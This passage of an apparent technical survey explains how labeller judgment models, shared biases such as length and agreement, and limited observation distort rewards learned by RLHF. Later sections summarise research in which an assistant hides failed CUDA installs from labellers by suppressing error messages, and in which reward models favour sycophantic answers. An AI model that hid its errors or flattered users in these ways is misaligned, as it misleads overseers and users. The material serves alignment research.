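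Abandoned chats are harder still, since a user may leave because the last answer solved the problem or because they have given up. Knowing that the options were "leave" and "continue" does not help if ψ always maps "leave" to failure.

### Judging against an imagined answer

A thumbs-up has no visible alternative, but Jeon and colleagues treat reward and punishment as a comparison with what the person expected. For a chatbot, this gives

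P(thumbs-up) = σ(β · (r(answer) − r(expected answer)))

Suppose a learner scores each answer by the log-odds of a thumbs-up. With β = 1, the score is the true reward minus the reward of the answer the user expected. If users' expectations depend only on the prompt, this subtracts the same constant from every answer to that prompt. In single-step RLHF, that doesn't change the ranking of policies, even if users are demanding about easy questions and forgiving about hard ones.

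If users expect more from one model than from another, that can change which answer the learner prefers. Suppose users expect an answer worth 0 from an old model and get one worth 1, but expect an answer worth 2 from a new model and get exactly that. They give the old model's answer a thumbs-up 73% of the time and the new model's 50% of the time, so the learner prefers the worse answer.

An imagined answer causes less error when labellers compare two responses, because its effect cancels out if they judge both against it. The effect does not cancel if they treat all good-enough responses as equal. Suppose two responses are worth 4 and 3, and a labeller is satisfied with anything above 2. The labeller picks one at random, and the learner infers that the responses are equally good.

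### Reward collected or quality of decisions

Even when the options are clear, people may judge them by a different quantity from the one the learner assumes. For behaviour with many steps, the usual assumption is that people compare partial return, the total reward collected within each fragment:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(reward collected in A − reward collected in B)

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead compare how far each fragment fell short of the best possible decisions:

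regret(A) = Σ [V⋆(s) − Q⋆(s, a)]

P(A preferred to B) = σ(regret(B) − regret(A))

The sum covers each state s and action a in the fragment. V⋆(s) is the expected return from acting optimally from s onwards, so each term is the amount lost by taking action a instead of the best one.

In one example, the agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its goal. One fragment shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and the other shows it taking two steps away. Both fragments have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model predicts an even split. But the agent that moved away ends up four steps further from the goal than the other, so its regret is 4 and the other's is 0. The regret model predicts that people prefer the fragment heading towards the goal 98% of the time.

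The two models also differ when outcomes depend on luck. Buying a lottery ticket that wins is better than not buying one under partial return, but under regret, buying a ticket is equally unwise whether it wins or loses.

Knox and colleagues tested both models on people in a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. The reward was +50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, and slightly negative for each move. They taught the rules and rewards to workers recruited online, then asked them to compare short drives. After removing people who had not understood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

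The regret model predicted these choices better than partial return, though neither was very good. Its average log loss was 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for coin flips, so it typically gave the option people chose a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return. In a more direct test, using pairs with the same difference in collected reward, people's choices still depended on how promising the start and end positions were, which partial return cannot explain.

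The regret model also learned better from small datasets, producing a nearly optimal policy more often than the partial-return model when given 18 to 91 labels. With 181 or more, both always produced one, though the regret model usually scored slightly higher. Knox and colleagues had even collected some of the pairs specifically to help the partial-return model, which did worse than random behaviour without them.

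The labellers knew the exact reward function, but Knox and colleagues designed the game so that bad moves were easy to spot and the best move was usually hard to find. The regret model assumes that labellers can recognise the best decisions. This assumption partly failed in the game, but the model still predicted their choices better. The assumption is even less likely to hold in fields that labellers don't know well.

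### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If people judge by regret and the learner assumes partial return, it learns the optimal advantage, Q⋆(s, a) − V⋆(s), instead of the reward. The optimal advantage is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for every other action. In the heater example, switching the heater on at 64°F has an advantage of 0, and leaving it off has an advantage of 6.56 − 8.1 = −1.54.

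Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) prove in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that an agent that treats the exact advantage as its reward has the same optimal policies. This is true even if the agent uses the wrong discount rate, because the best achievable value is 0 in every state and there is no future gain to discount.

Skalse and Abate's results imply the stronger claim that the partial-return model is robust to labellers who judge by regret, provided that the comparisons determine the ordering of policies when that model is correct. This follows from Lemma 2.2, because the advantage is the original reward after potential shaping with Φ = V⋆, averaged over next states, and so preserves the whole ordering of policies at the right discount rate.

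That proviso can fail. If labellers only compare fragments of equal length, adding the same constant to the reward for every step changes none of their choices, but it can change what the agent does when episodes vary in length. Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and the episode ends at the goal. The agent then reaches the goal as quickly as it can. If the learned reward is higher by 2 at every step, the agent gets +1 per step and avoids the goal forever.

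Knox and colleagues used simulated regret-based labels in 90 small gridworlds to compare an agent that treated the learned advantage as a reward with one that took the action with the highest advantage. The results differed in only 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of these, the total learned reward for going round a loop predicted which agent would do better. An agent that maximises reward never finishes if any loop has a positive total, but if every loop has a negative total, it always finishes, even when carrying on would be better.

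One remedy is to include fragments that continue after the end of an episode, with a reward of 0 for each extra step. In 30 gridworlds, this brought the highest learned advantage in each state closer to 0, but not exactly to 0. Taking the action with the highest advantage avoids the problem completely, because adding a constant does not change which action that is.

### Whole answers, half-finished answers and conversations

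For complete answers to a single prompt, the two models are identical. The regret of answer y is V⋆(x) − r(x, y), and V⋆(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels and leaves the Bradley–Terry formula. Treating each token as a step makes no difference, because the regrets of the tokens add up to the regret of the whole answer.

The partial return and regret models make different predictions when labellers judge unfinished answers. Suppose labellers compare the first halves of two solutions to a maths problem, and only a finished solution earns a reward. Neither half has earned any reward, so the partial return model predicts that labellers choose each equally often. If the best possible ending would make one solution worth 3 and the other worth 1, the regret model predicts that labellers prefer the more promising half 88% of the time.

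Regret also has a weakness, because V⋆ assumes that a half-finished solution will be completed optimally. A language model that has made a mistake may build on it, and a labeller who expects this will judge the half-finished solution more harshly than regret predicts. Marklund and Van Roy have proposed a related model that does not assume optimal behaviour after the part being judged.

The models also predict different preferences in conversations. Suppose a user asks a vague question. A guess is worth 1 immediately, and the rest of the conversation can add at most 1 more. A clarifying question is worth 0 immediately but allows up to 3 more later. Labellers prefer the guess 73% of the time if they judge the immediate result, but prefer the clarifying question 73% of the time if they judge by regret.

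Knox and colleagues point out that the developers of ChatGPT and similar systems trained them as if the conversation ended after each answer. This ignores later turns if the scores are rewards, but if they are advantages, they already account for those turns, and picking the answer with the highest score is correct. The code is the same in both cases, so whether the chatbot learns to ask clarifying questions depends on whether the labellers considered the rest of the conversation when they compared answers.

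The invariance results imply a further problem for training on whole conversations. Comparisons leave a constant in the reward undetermined for each prompt, and here each state of the conversation is a prompt. These constants are no longer harmless, because the policy's answers influence what the user says next and therefore which state comes next.

Suppose the reward model scores every reply to a frustrated user 1 point higher. Comparing two replies at the same point in a conversation would not reveal this, because both get the extra point. But if a developer adds up the scores over all turns, an answer that scores 2 points lower but leaves the user frustrated for the next five turns raises the total by 3 points.

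Knox and colleagues removed such constants in their gridworlds by shifting the scores so that the best action in every state scored 0. They advise against doing this in practice, because it could change the optimal policies if labellers actually judge by partial return. It would also be hard to do for a language model, since nobody can check every possible answer to find the best one.

### Asking people to fit the model

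A developer can ask people to judge in the way the model assumes, instead of changing the model to fit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Some participants were shown each drive's collected reward or its regret. Others learned to calculate one of these quantities, then judged drives in the same game or in a new one set in space. For a further group, only the question changed. They were asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making", instead of "Which path do you prefer?"

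The table gives the percentage of choices that matched each rule, first for people who had no special help and then for people steered towards that rule.

| Method | Collected reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training in the same game | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, then a new game | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Changing the question | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

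Without steering, people's choices matched regret more often than collected reward in every experiment. This supports the earlier study, though the two share several authors. Showing people the quantity and training them in the same game both had clear effects. Training people to judge by regret did not carry over to the new game, perhaps because they were tired, as they reported more difficulty concentrating than those trained to judge by collected reward.

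The samples were small, with about 40 people per group when the quantity was on the screen and only 9 or 10 in the other experiments. The significance tests probably overstate the certainty of the results, because they treated every label as a separate observation although each person gave up to 50. In the experiment on wording, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues discarded data from 33 of the 60 participants because they failed the checks on understanding and attention.

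People trained in the same game to judge by partial return (the reward collected), as the learner's model assumes, followed that rule much more closely than untrained people did. Yet the learner recovered worse reward functions from the trained people's labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the information that partial return leaves out.

Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random teleportation, one question was meant to make people consider both the reward so far and the prospects at the end of the drive. It didn't significantly move them towards judging by both, but it did move them towards judging by regret.

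All of these experiments used simple games with a known reward function, so researchers could check whether people followed the rule. People who label chatbot answers have no such function from which to calculate a score. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore think changing the question is more practical when explicit training is difficult, and expect their approach to be most useful for language models that work on longer tasks. They also cite research showing that people sometimes override their own judgement when they know their answers will train an AI system, which would add another quantity that the standard formula leaves out.

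When labellers compare answers in a conversation, the wording of the question should match the training method. A developer who trains one answer at a time could ask which answer the labeller would rather continue from, because the score then has to include what happens later. A developer who adds up the scores from every turn could ask which answer is more useful on its own, but only if something else fixes the constant for each conversation state.

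## Labellers who reward the wrong features

Labellers may see both answers, judge each as a whole, and still favour one for something unrelated to quality, such as its length, confident tone or agreement with the user. Comparisons alone can't reveal this bias. The reason comes from an IRL result that also applies in full to RLHF. Extra assumptions can separate the bias from quality, but recent attempts to correct reward models have had mixed results.

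### A taste that looks like a reward

Suppose labellers add a bonus b(x, y) to the true reward r(x, y) of each response:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) + b(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − b(x, y₂) )

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with r + b in place of r, so the image condition holds and the learner finds r + b. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) starts from a similar assumption, splitting the learned reward into a quality part and a length part.

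Suppose a 100-word answer is worth 1.0 and a padded 300-word version is worth 0.8. If labellers add 0.2 per 100 words, the learned scores are 1.2 and 1.4. Labellers then choose the padded answer 55% of the time, compared with 45% without this bias. The effect is larger when the learned scores are optimised. Best-of-N sampling always picks the padded answer over the short one. Under a KL penalty with λ = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the policy gives the padded answer 88% of the time, compared with 12% without the bias.

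By Lemma 2.2, the bonus for length is harmless only if adding it to the true reward leaves the order of policies unchanged. This would happen if the bonus were the same for every answer to a prompt or proportional to the true reward, but a preference for longer answers generally meets neither condition.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that checking whether labellers agree with one another does not remove a bias they share. A shared taste can make the data look cleaner by raising agreement. Two unbiased labellers comparing equally good answers agree half the time. If one answer is 500 words longer and both labellers have the taste described above, they agree 61% of the time.

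### Opposite wishes, identical choices

Skalse and Abate's theorems assume that the learner has already chosen a human model. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what happens if the learner has to infer the human model as well as the reward function. They call this model a planner, which is any function that turns a reward function into behaviour.

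Every reward function is compatible with every possible behaviour (Theorem 1), because for any reward function and any behaviour, there is a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour. Even opposite reward functions can fit the same behaviour. A rational person who wants a warm room and a perfectly anti-rational person who wants a cold one both switch the heater on at 64°F.

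Armstrong and Mindermann write about actions, but their argument requires only that the planner can be any function from rewards to data, so it applies equally to a table of preferences. Each row below predicts that labellers choose the padded answer 55% of the time.

| How labellers choose | Reward of short answer | Reward of padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| By reward alone | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| By reward plus 0.2 per 100 words | 1.0 | 0.8 |
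| By taste alone | 0 | 0 |
| By reward, but favouring the worse answer | −1.2 | −1.4 |

Standard RLHF assumes the first row. More comparisons would only measure the 55% more precisely, and Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the learner knows the person's behaviour perfectly. They also cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues which implies that, for any policy, some compatible reward function makes the agent's regret at least half the worst possible.

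Preferring the simplest explanation does not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. Reversing both takes little more than two minus signs, so the reversed explanation is almost as simple as the original. The explanation that people want exactly what they choose is among the simplest, because it contains no biases. The true explanation is probably more complicated, because it would have to specify, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true explanation is more complicated but do not prove it, and their other results on simplicity assume a programming language in which operations such as negation are short.

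They conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how rational they are, which observation alone can't supply.

### What modest assumptions can do

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested two such assumptions on simulated people in 14 × 14 gridworlds. Some were shortsighted, for instance, or misjudged risks, and half of the simulated people chose with Boltzmann noise. The learner used a neural network to model how they planned, and assumed that each person planned the same way in every gridworld.

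In one version, Shah and colleagues also gave the learner the true reward in 7,000 of 8,000 gridworlds. In another, they gave it no rewards, and it started with a model of optimal planning, then adjusted the model and the inferred rewards together. They measured how much of the maximum reward an agent would get by planning with the inferred reward function.

| What the learner assumed | Average share of maximum reward |
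|---|---|
| Known rewards in some gridworlds | 90% |
| Planning close to optimal | 86% |
| Boltzmann-rational planning | 80% |
| Optimal planning | 67% |
| Neither known rewards nor near-optimal planning | 3% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's result in practice. The other rows show that fairly weak assumptions can be enough for the learner to succeed, at least in small simulations. But the neural network was an imperfect planner, and its planning errors lost about as much performance as learning the biases gained. For an optimal person, an exact planner reached 98%, against 87% for the network trained on known rewards. However, the exact planner's share fell to 9% when the person was Boltzmann-rational.

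A bias can even be useful if the learner knows about it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole whatever the rewards on either side of it, so the learner can't infer anything about those rewards from their choice. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the learner which one is larger.

In RLHF, the equivalent of a known reward is a pair of answers whose difference in quality the developer already knows. Suppose labellers compare an answer with the same answer plus 200 words of filler, and prefer the longer one 60% of the time. If the filler is worth nothing, the log-odds of 0.4 must come from the labellers' taste, which implies a bonus of 0.2 per 100 words. Subtracting this bonus from the learned scores of 1.2 and 1.4 in the earlier example gives the true rewards of 1.0 and 0.8. The calculation assumes that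 the filler is worthless and that labellers have the same taste when they judge other answers, and the developer cannot confirm either assumption from the labels.

### How much labellers like agreement

The best-studied example is labellers' preference for responses that agree with the user. Language models that flatter users or endorse their mistakes are called sycophantic, and many researchers have blamed human labels for this behaviour. Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

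*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examines three datasets of human comparisons. HH-RLHF is an Anthropic dataset labelled by crowdworkers, Chatbot Arena contains votes by real users, and Community Alignment has labels from people in five countries. A language model graded how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. On 299 test items, its judgements of whether the agreement was inappropriate matched the human majority 92% of the time.

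The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the preferred response was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one.

| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two responses were most often equally agreeable. When they differed, labellers chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment.

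These figures do not measure the bonus b directly. When a user is right, a good answer agrees with them, so the second row may reflect the quality of the answers rather than a taste for agreement. The third row is more worrying, but only for Chatbot Arena. Agreeable responses may also differ in ways the study did not control for. The data don't show that labellers everywhere reward flattery, although a reward model trained on many valid claims could still learn to reward agreement in general.

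*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the condition under which biased labels lead to a biased reward. For a prompt containing a false belief, it pairs every response that endorses the belief with every response that corrects it. If the Bradley–Terry model fits, endorsing responses get a higher average reward than correcting ones exactly when the log-odds of preferring them, averaged over these pairs, are positive (Theorem 4).

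Labellers can favour endorsement in most pairs and correction can still get the higher average reward. Suppose they prefer the endorsing response 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth. The average log-odds is then −0.11, which favours correction. If the model doesn't fit perfectly, the bias has to be large enough to outweigh the error in the fit (Theorem 5). When preferences are between 10% and 90%, an average error of one percentage point can cancel an average log-odds of up to 0.11.

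Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour endorsement by having a language model write 64 endorsing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt. Public reward models gave the endorsing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Best-of-N sampling made the output more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when users label responses to their own prompts, because a labeller who shares the user's misconception will prefer responses that confirm it.

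### Biases in current reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them near the top of a public leaderboard. To test for length bias, they paired wrong answers to school maths problems with correct answers of about 170 words, and then with padded versions of the same correct answers, of about 480 words. The oldest model showed the familiar bias towards long answers. Several newer ones were biased against length and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had trained them on data meant to remove the bias towards length, and seem to have overcorrected.

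All five models also penalised hedging. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers, the models' accuracy at picking those answers fell by an average of 22.6%. The researchers also added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that a reward model would otherwise get right. The five models then favoured the wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time.

These experiments show what the reward models score highly, but not why. A reward model may score confident answers highly because of the labellers, the underlying language model or gaps in the training data.

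### What corrections have achieved

Most corrections target one feature at a time. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports higher win rates than earlier methods after adjusting for length. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a training term that discourages the reward model from relying on length, and reports better results than a simple length penalty.

Fein and colleagues instead changed reward models after training. They compared a model's internal activity on padded and concise versions of the same correct answers, then removed the average difference before the model computed its score. As in the filler example, this requires knowing that the two versions are equally good. When each reward model chose among 64 responses, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Accuracy on a general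 benchmark fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The same method reduced the penalty on hedging but failed for sycophancy, because Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without side effects such as less agreement with users who were right. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained policy as little as possible. They have not tested it in training, and it requires a reliable way to detect when a response endorses a false belief.

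Removing one bias can also make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty on length. Average responses shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, training changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. A likely reason is that hedging adds words, and reward models already score it lower.

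An ordinary test of the reward model can miss this. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or overcorrects, even if the true reward of every response is known. The outcome also depends on the starting model, which the test leaves out. They recommend training a policy, or at least selecting responses with the corrected reward model, and then measuring several features of the results. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed had enough reported evidence to meet this standard.

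They also retested a published length correction on five reward models. The average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts together. But within individual prompts, the four newer models now favoured shorter answers, and three had a stronger length bias than before. The within-prompt result matters more for RLHF, because the policy chooses among answers to the same prompt.

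### When a language model writes the labels

Language models used as judges also favour certain features, including some that people may not. One example is position bias, a preference for whichever answer comes first or last. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts it at up to 10–15 percentage points.

Position bias is easy to remove because it depends only on the order of the answers, so averaging over both orders cancels it. Suppose one answer is better by 1 and the judge adds 0.4 to whichever answer comes first. The judge prefers the better answer 80% of the time when it comes first and 65% when it comes second. The log-odds are 1.4 and 0.6, which average to the true gap of 1. Developers often use a cruder method, asking for one verdict in each order and recording a tie if the two disagree.

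Length bias differs from judge to judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models as judges, using answers padded with filler and answers with useful content removed. Three favoured longer answers regardless of content, while Claude and GPT-4o penalised filler but rewarded completeness. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), judges that handle both images and text were more vulnerable to padding than to changes in order.

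A judge may also favour its own writing, which researchers call self-preference. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) notes that a model may prefer its own answer simply because that answer is better, so the difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann describe applies here too.

Some biases come from the instructions given to labellers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring guides for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The guide for social harmony included an instruction to reward responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they trained one small model with its guide and another with a guide favouring the opposite value. The first model agreed inappropriately more often for all 20 values, averaging 39.9% against 36.9% for the second. They had picked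 these values expecting this effect, and 20 random values gave mixed results. Still, a developer can read and correct a written guide, which is harder to do with a crowdworker's private taste.

### Asking a judge again and again

Measuring preferences through repeated queries is much cheaper with a language model as the judge than with a person. Telling a 60% preference from an even split takes about 100 judgements, which by Lambert's figures cost at least $100 from people and less than $1 from a language model. Memory of the previous comparison and boredom also don't affect a model's verdicts, so a developer can change one feature at a time and ask again. If the model always gives the same verdict on a given pair, the developer can use 100 different pairs instead.

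Repetition alone can make the estimate of r + b more precise, but it can't separate the two terms. To isolate b, the developer has to make a change that doesn't affect quality. Swapping the order of the answers certainly meets this condition, and adding filler meets it if the filler is worthless. Self-preference is harder to isolate, because rewriting an answer in another model's style may also make it better or worse.

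For maths problems, a developer can check whether a judge prefers its own wrong answers to another model's correct ones, but open-ended tasks have no answer key to check against. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) studies self-preference on open-ended tasks and makes a first attempt to reduce it by changing the judge's training data and the style of the responses.

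## Labellers who cannot see or check what happened

Some labelling errors come from mistaken beliefs about what happened rather than from a fixed bias, such as a taste for long answers. A labeller who wants working code may still approve a program with a hidden bug. The IRL equivalent is a person who acts on false beliefs about their surroundings. Either mistake can lead to a wrong reward, but the problem is worse in RLHF because training makes the outputs that fool labellers more common.

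### Acting on false beliefs

A person who keeps switching the heater off at 66°F may want 70°F and wrongly believe that the heater will warm the room by another 4 degrees after it is switched off. An observer who assumes that the person knows how the heater works will infer that the person wants 66°F. By Skalse and Abate's transition-function theorem, even a slightly false belief can make the inferred reward badly wrong in the worst case.

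Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, try to infer the beliefs as well. They use the maximal causal entropy model, but assume that people plan with their own transition function T instead of the real one:

Q(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′) ], with the next state s′ drawn from T

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Ordinary IRL assumes the transition model T and solves for the reward R. Reddy and colleagues first watch people perform tasks with known rewards and find the T that makes their actions most likely. They then use that T to infer rewards in new tasks.

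A single known task is not enough, because the learner could explain any behaviour by supposing that the person expects every action to lead straight to the goal. Using several tasks with different goals makes this explanation harder to fit to the person's behaviour. It also helps to assume that people expect only outcomes that some action could really produce.

In a simulated gridworld, standard IRL learned the wrong rewards from people with false beliefs, but learned accurate rewards once it used the inferred beliefs. A method that learned rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than IRL with the inferred beliefs. Reddy and colleagues connect its weaker performance to Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result.

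They also tested 12 people on Lunar Lander, with nine possible landing sites. The players seemed to underestimate gravity, and their actions best fit a belief that the game ran slower than it did. Software then used these inferred beliefs to work out where each player expected the craft to go next, and chose the action that would actually take it there. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. The result suggests that the inferred beliefs were roughly right, but the study with people did not test whether using them leads to better inferred rewards. The belief models were also small, with at most seven parameters in the continuous tasks.

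### Judging from a log

Labellers have to work out what the model did, even though they don't have to act in the environment themselves. If an assistant runs commands or searches the web, labellers may see only part of its work.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model this by separating the episode s, which is everything that happened, from the observation o, which is what the labeller saw. The labeller has a belief B(s | o), the probability of each episode given the observation, and judges by expected return:

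Ĝ(o) = Σ B(s | o) · G(s)

Here G(s) is the true return of the episode. The labeller's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with Ĝ(o), the return the labeller expects given observation o, as the reward. The learner wrongly assumes that labellers saw everything. If a given episode always produces the same observation, the learner assigns that episode a return of Ĝ(o) plus a constant. Two episodes that look the same to labellers therefore get the same score, even if their true returns differ.

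If the reward model scores whole episodes, these scores fit the comparisons perfectly, so the labels cannot reveal the mistake. The same is true of a preference for long answers.

To describe what goes wrong, Lang and colleagues define a policy's overestimation error as the average amount by which labellers overrate its episodes, counting the others as zero. The underestimation error is the same for episodes they underrate. It follows that

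apparent value = true value + overestimation error − underestimation error

A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if its overestimation error and apparent value are both higher. It shows overjustification if its underestimation error and true value are both lower. In the paper's example of overjustification, a PhD student spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

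Theorem 4.5 compares a policy that only appears optimal with an optimal policy that appears worse. If observations are deterministic, the policy that appears optimal must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from the equation above, because that policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the optimal one, so it must have a higher overestimation error or a lower underestimation error.

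### An assistant that hides its errors

In one of the paper's examples, an assistant installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running computations on graphics cards. Installing the drivers adds 1 to the reward, and a working CUDA adds another 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5, or 6 if the assistant used a command that hides error messages.

The labeller sees only the log. If only the drivers appear in it, the assistant may have stopped there (a total of 1) or tried to install CUDA and hidden the failure (a total of −5). A labeller who thinks these equally likely values the log at −2. A log with a visible CUDA failure is worth −4, so hiding the failure makes the episode look better.

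The table shows how this affects the assistant's options in two settings. "Suspicion" is the probability the labeller assigns to a hidden failure when the log doesn't mention CUDA.

| After installing the drivers | True value (50% success) | Apparent value (50% suspicion) | True value (10% success) | Apparent value (90% suspicion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
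| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first setting, the best policy is to try CUDA with normal logging, but hiding errors looks better to labellers. RLHF therefore selects the policy that hides errors, and labellers overrate it by 1.5, which is an example of deceptive inflation.

With these rewards, the assistant would no longer gain by hiding errors if labellers' suspicion exceeded 5/6. But suspicion does harm in the second setting, where installing CUDA usually fails. The assistant should stop after installing the drivers, but labellers take the resulting log as a sign of a hidden failure. Trying CUDA openly looks better to them, because even a visible failure is less suspicious than a log that doesn't mention CUDA. RLHF therefore selects this policy, an example of overjustification, although its reward is 3.5 lower than that of stopping.

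Lang and colleagues confirmed both results by training on the choice probabilities of simulated labellers. They have not shown how often real labellers face such choices. Their model also assumes that people compute expected returns, an assumption they call unrealistic.

### When the learner knows what labellers believe

If the problem is that the learner ignores labellers' beliefs, including those beliefs in the human model solves it only when the beliefs and the observations together contain enough information.

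The robustness results don't carry over to the CUDA example. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant used the command that hides errors. Suppose labellers who see this log think both cases are equally likely. Adding 4 to the reward for success with the command and subtracting 4 from the reward for success without it cancel out on average, so the labellers' choices stay the same. With these changed rewards, hiding errors would be worth 5 in the first setting and normal logging would be worth 1.5. A learner that knows exactly what labellers believe could therefore still conclude that the assistant should hide errors.

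Theorem 5.2 gives the general condition. Write B for the table of beliefs and Γ for the map from rewards to returns. The comparisons determine the return function, up to a constant, exactly when

ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}

Any change to the rewards that alters the return of some episode must also have a nonzero expected effect for at least one observation.

The condition holds in a similar example with Python and NumPy, a numerical computing package. Stopping after installing Python produces the same log as silently installing NumPy. But the learner can infer the value of stopping from other episodes that contain the same states, and then use the labeller's rating of the shared log to infer the value of silent success.

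That solution requires an episode's score to be the sum of rewards for separate states. If the reward model can instead give each whole episode any score, comparisons cannot separate two episodes that look the same to the labeller, and can determine at most a weighted average of their scores. The usual description of RLHF as a single-step problem therefore makes the ambiguity harder to remove.

Lang and colleagues simulated four settings in which standard RLHF failed to find the best policy. A learner that knew the labellers' beliefs found it in every setting except the first in the table. Lang and colleagues attributed one of these three successes to luck because ambiguity remained.

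When no ambiguity remains, a small enough error in what the learner assumes about the labellers' beliefs causes only a small error in the returns it infers (Theorem 5.4).

A developer could estimate a labeller's beliefs as Reddy and colleagues did, from episodes with known rewards. If a labeller values a log at −2, and its two possible explanations are worth 1 and −5, the labeller must consider them equally likely.

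### Describing beliefs with features

Nobody forms a probability for every possible sequence of events in a long programming task. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore assume that people think in terms of features, such as whether a program works. The same weights θ apply to the true features and to the ones that the labeller believes are present:

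true return = θ · φ_true(episode)

labeller's rating = θ · φ_believed(observation)

For simplicity, the main analysis uses numerical ratings instead of comparisons.

Suppose a labeller gives a program 2 points for working and 1 point for being readable. They give one readable program 3 points because they believe it works, though it has a bug, and another readable program 1 point because they see it crash. A learner that is given the labeller's belief about each program can infer both weights and correct the buggy program's score from 3 to 1, even if the labeller never notices the bug.

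But if the labeller thinks that every readable program works and every unreadable one fails, the ratings are always 3 or 0. They show that the two features are worth 3 together, but not how much each is worth.

Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the true features of every possible episode are a linear combination of the features that labellers believe they see in various observations (Theorem 2.11). The ambiguity can therefore disappear even if labellers hold many false beliefs, provided those beliefs vary enough.

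However, the learner has to know the true features, including whether the program works. Lang and Forré give the example of a labeller who isn't competent to check an attempted proof. Knowing that the labeller believes the proof helps only if there is another way to find out whether it is correct.

They show that an inexact belief model can be sufficient if it can represent everything the exact one could and still leaves no ambiguity. They propose building such a model from the internal representations of a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model, but leave testing this preliminary idea to future experiments.

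### Why training makes the mistakes more common

In IRL, a person's mistakes don't depend on what the learner infers. Someone who underestimates gravity in Lunar Lander will crash the same way whatever reward the learner assigns to landing. In RLHF, labellers judge the policy's outputs, so changing the policy can affect how often they are wrong.

Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly 10% of the time, and 10% of its wrong answers fool labellers. Out of 100 answers, labellers approve the 10 correct ones and 9 wrong ones, so they make 9 mistakes. If training then removes every answer they would reject and keeps the rest in the same proportions, labellers will approve every answer and make about 47 mistakes per 100.

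| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 10% | 53% |
| Answers that labellers misjudge | 9% | 47% |
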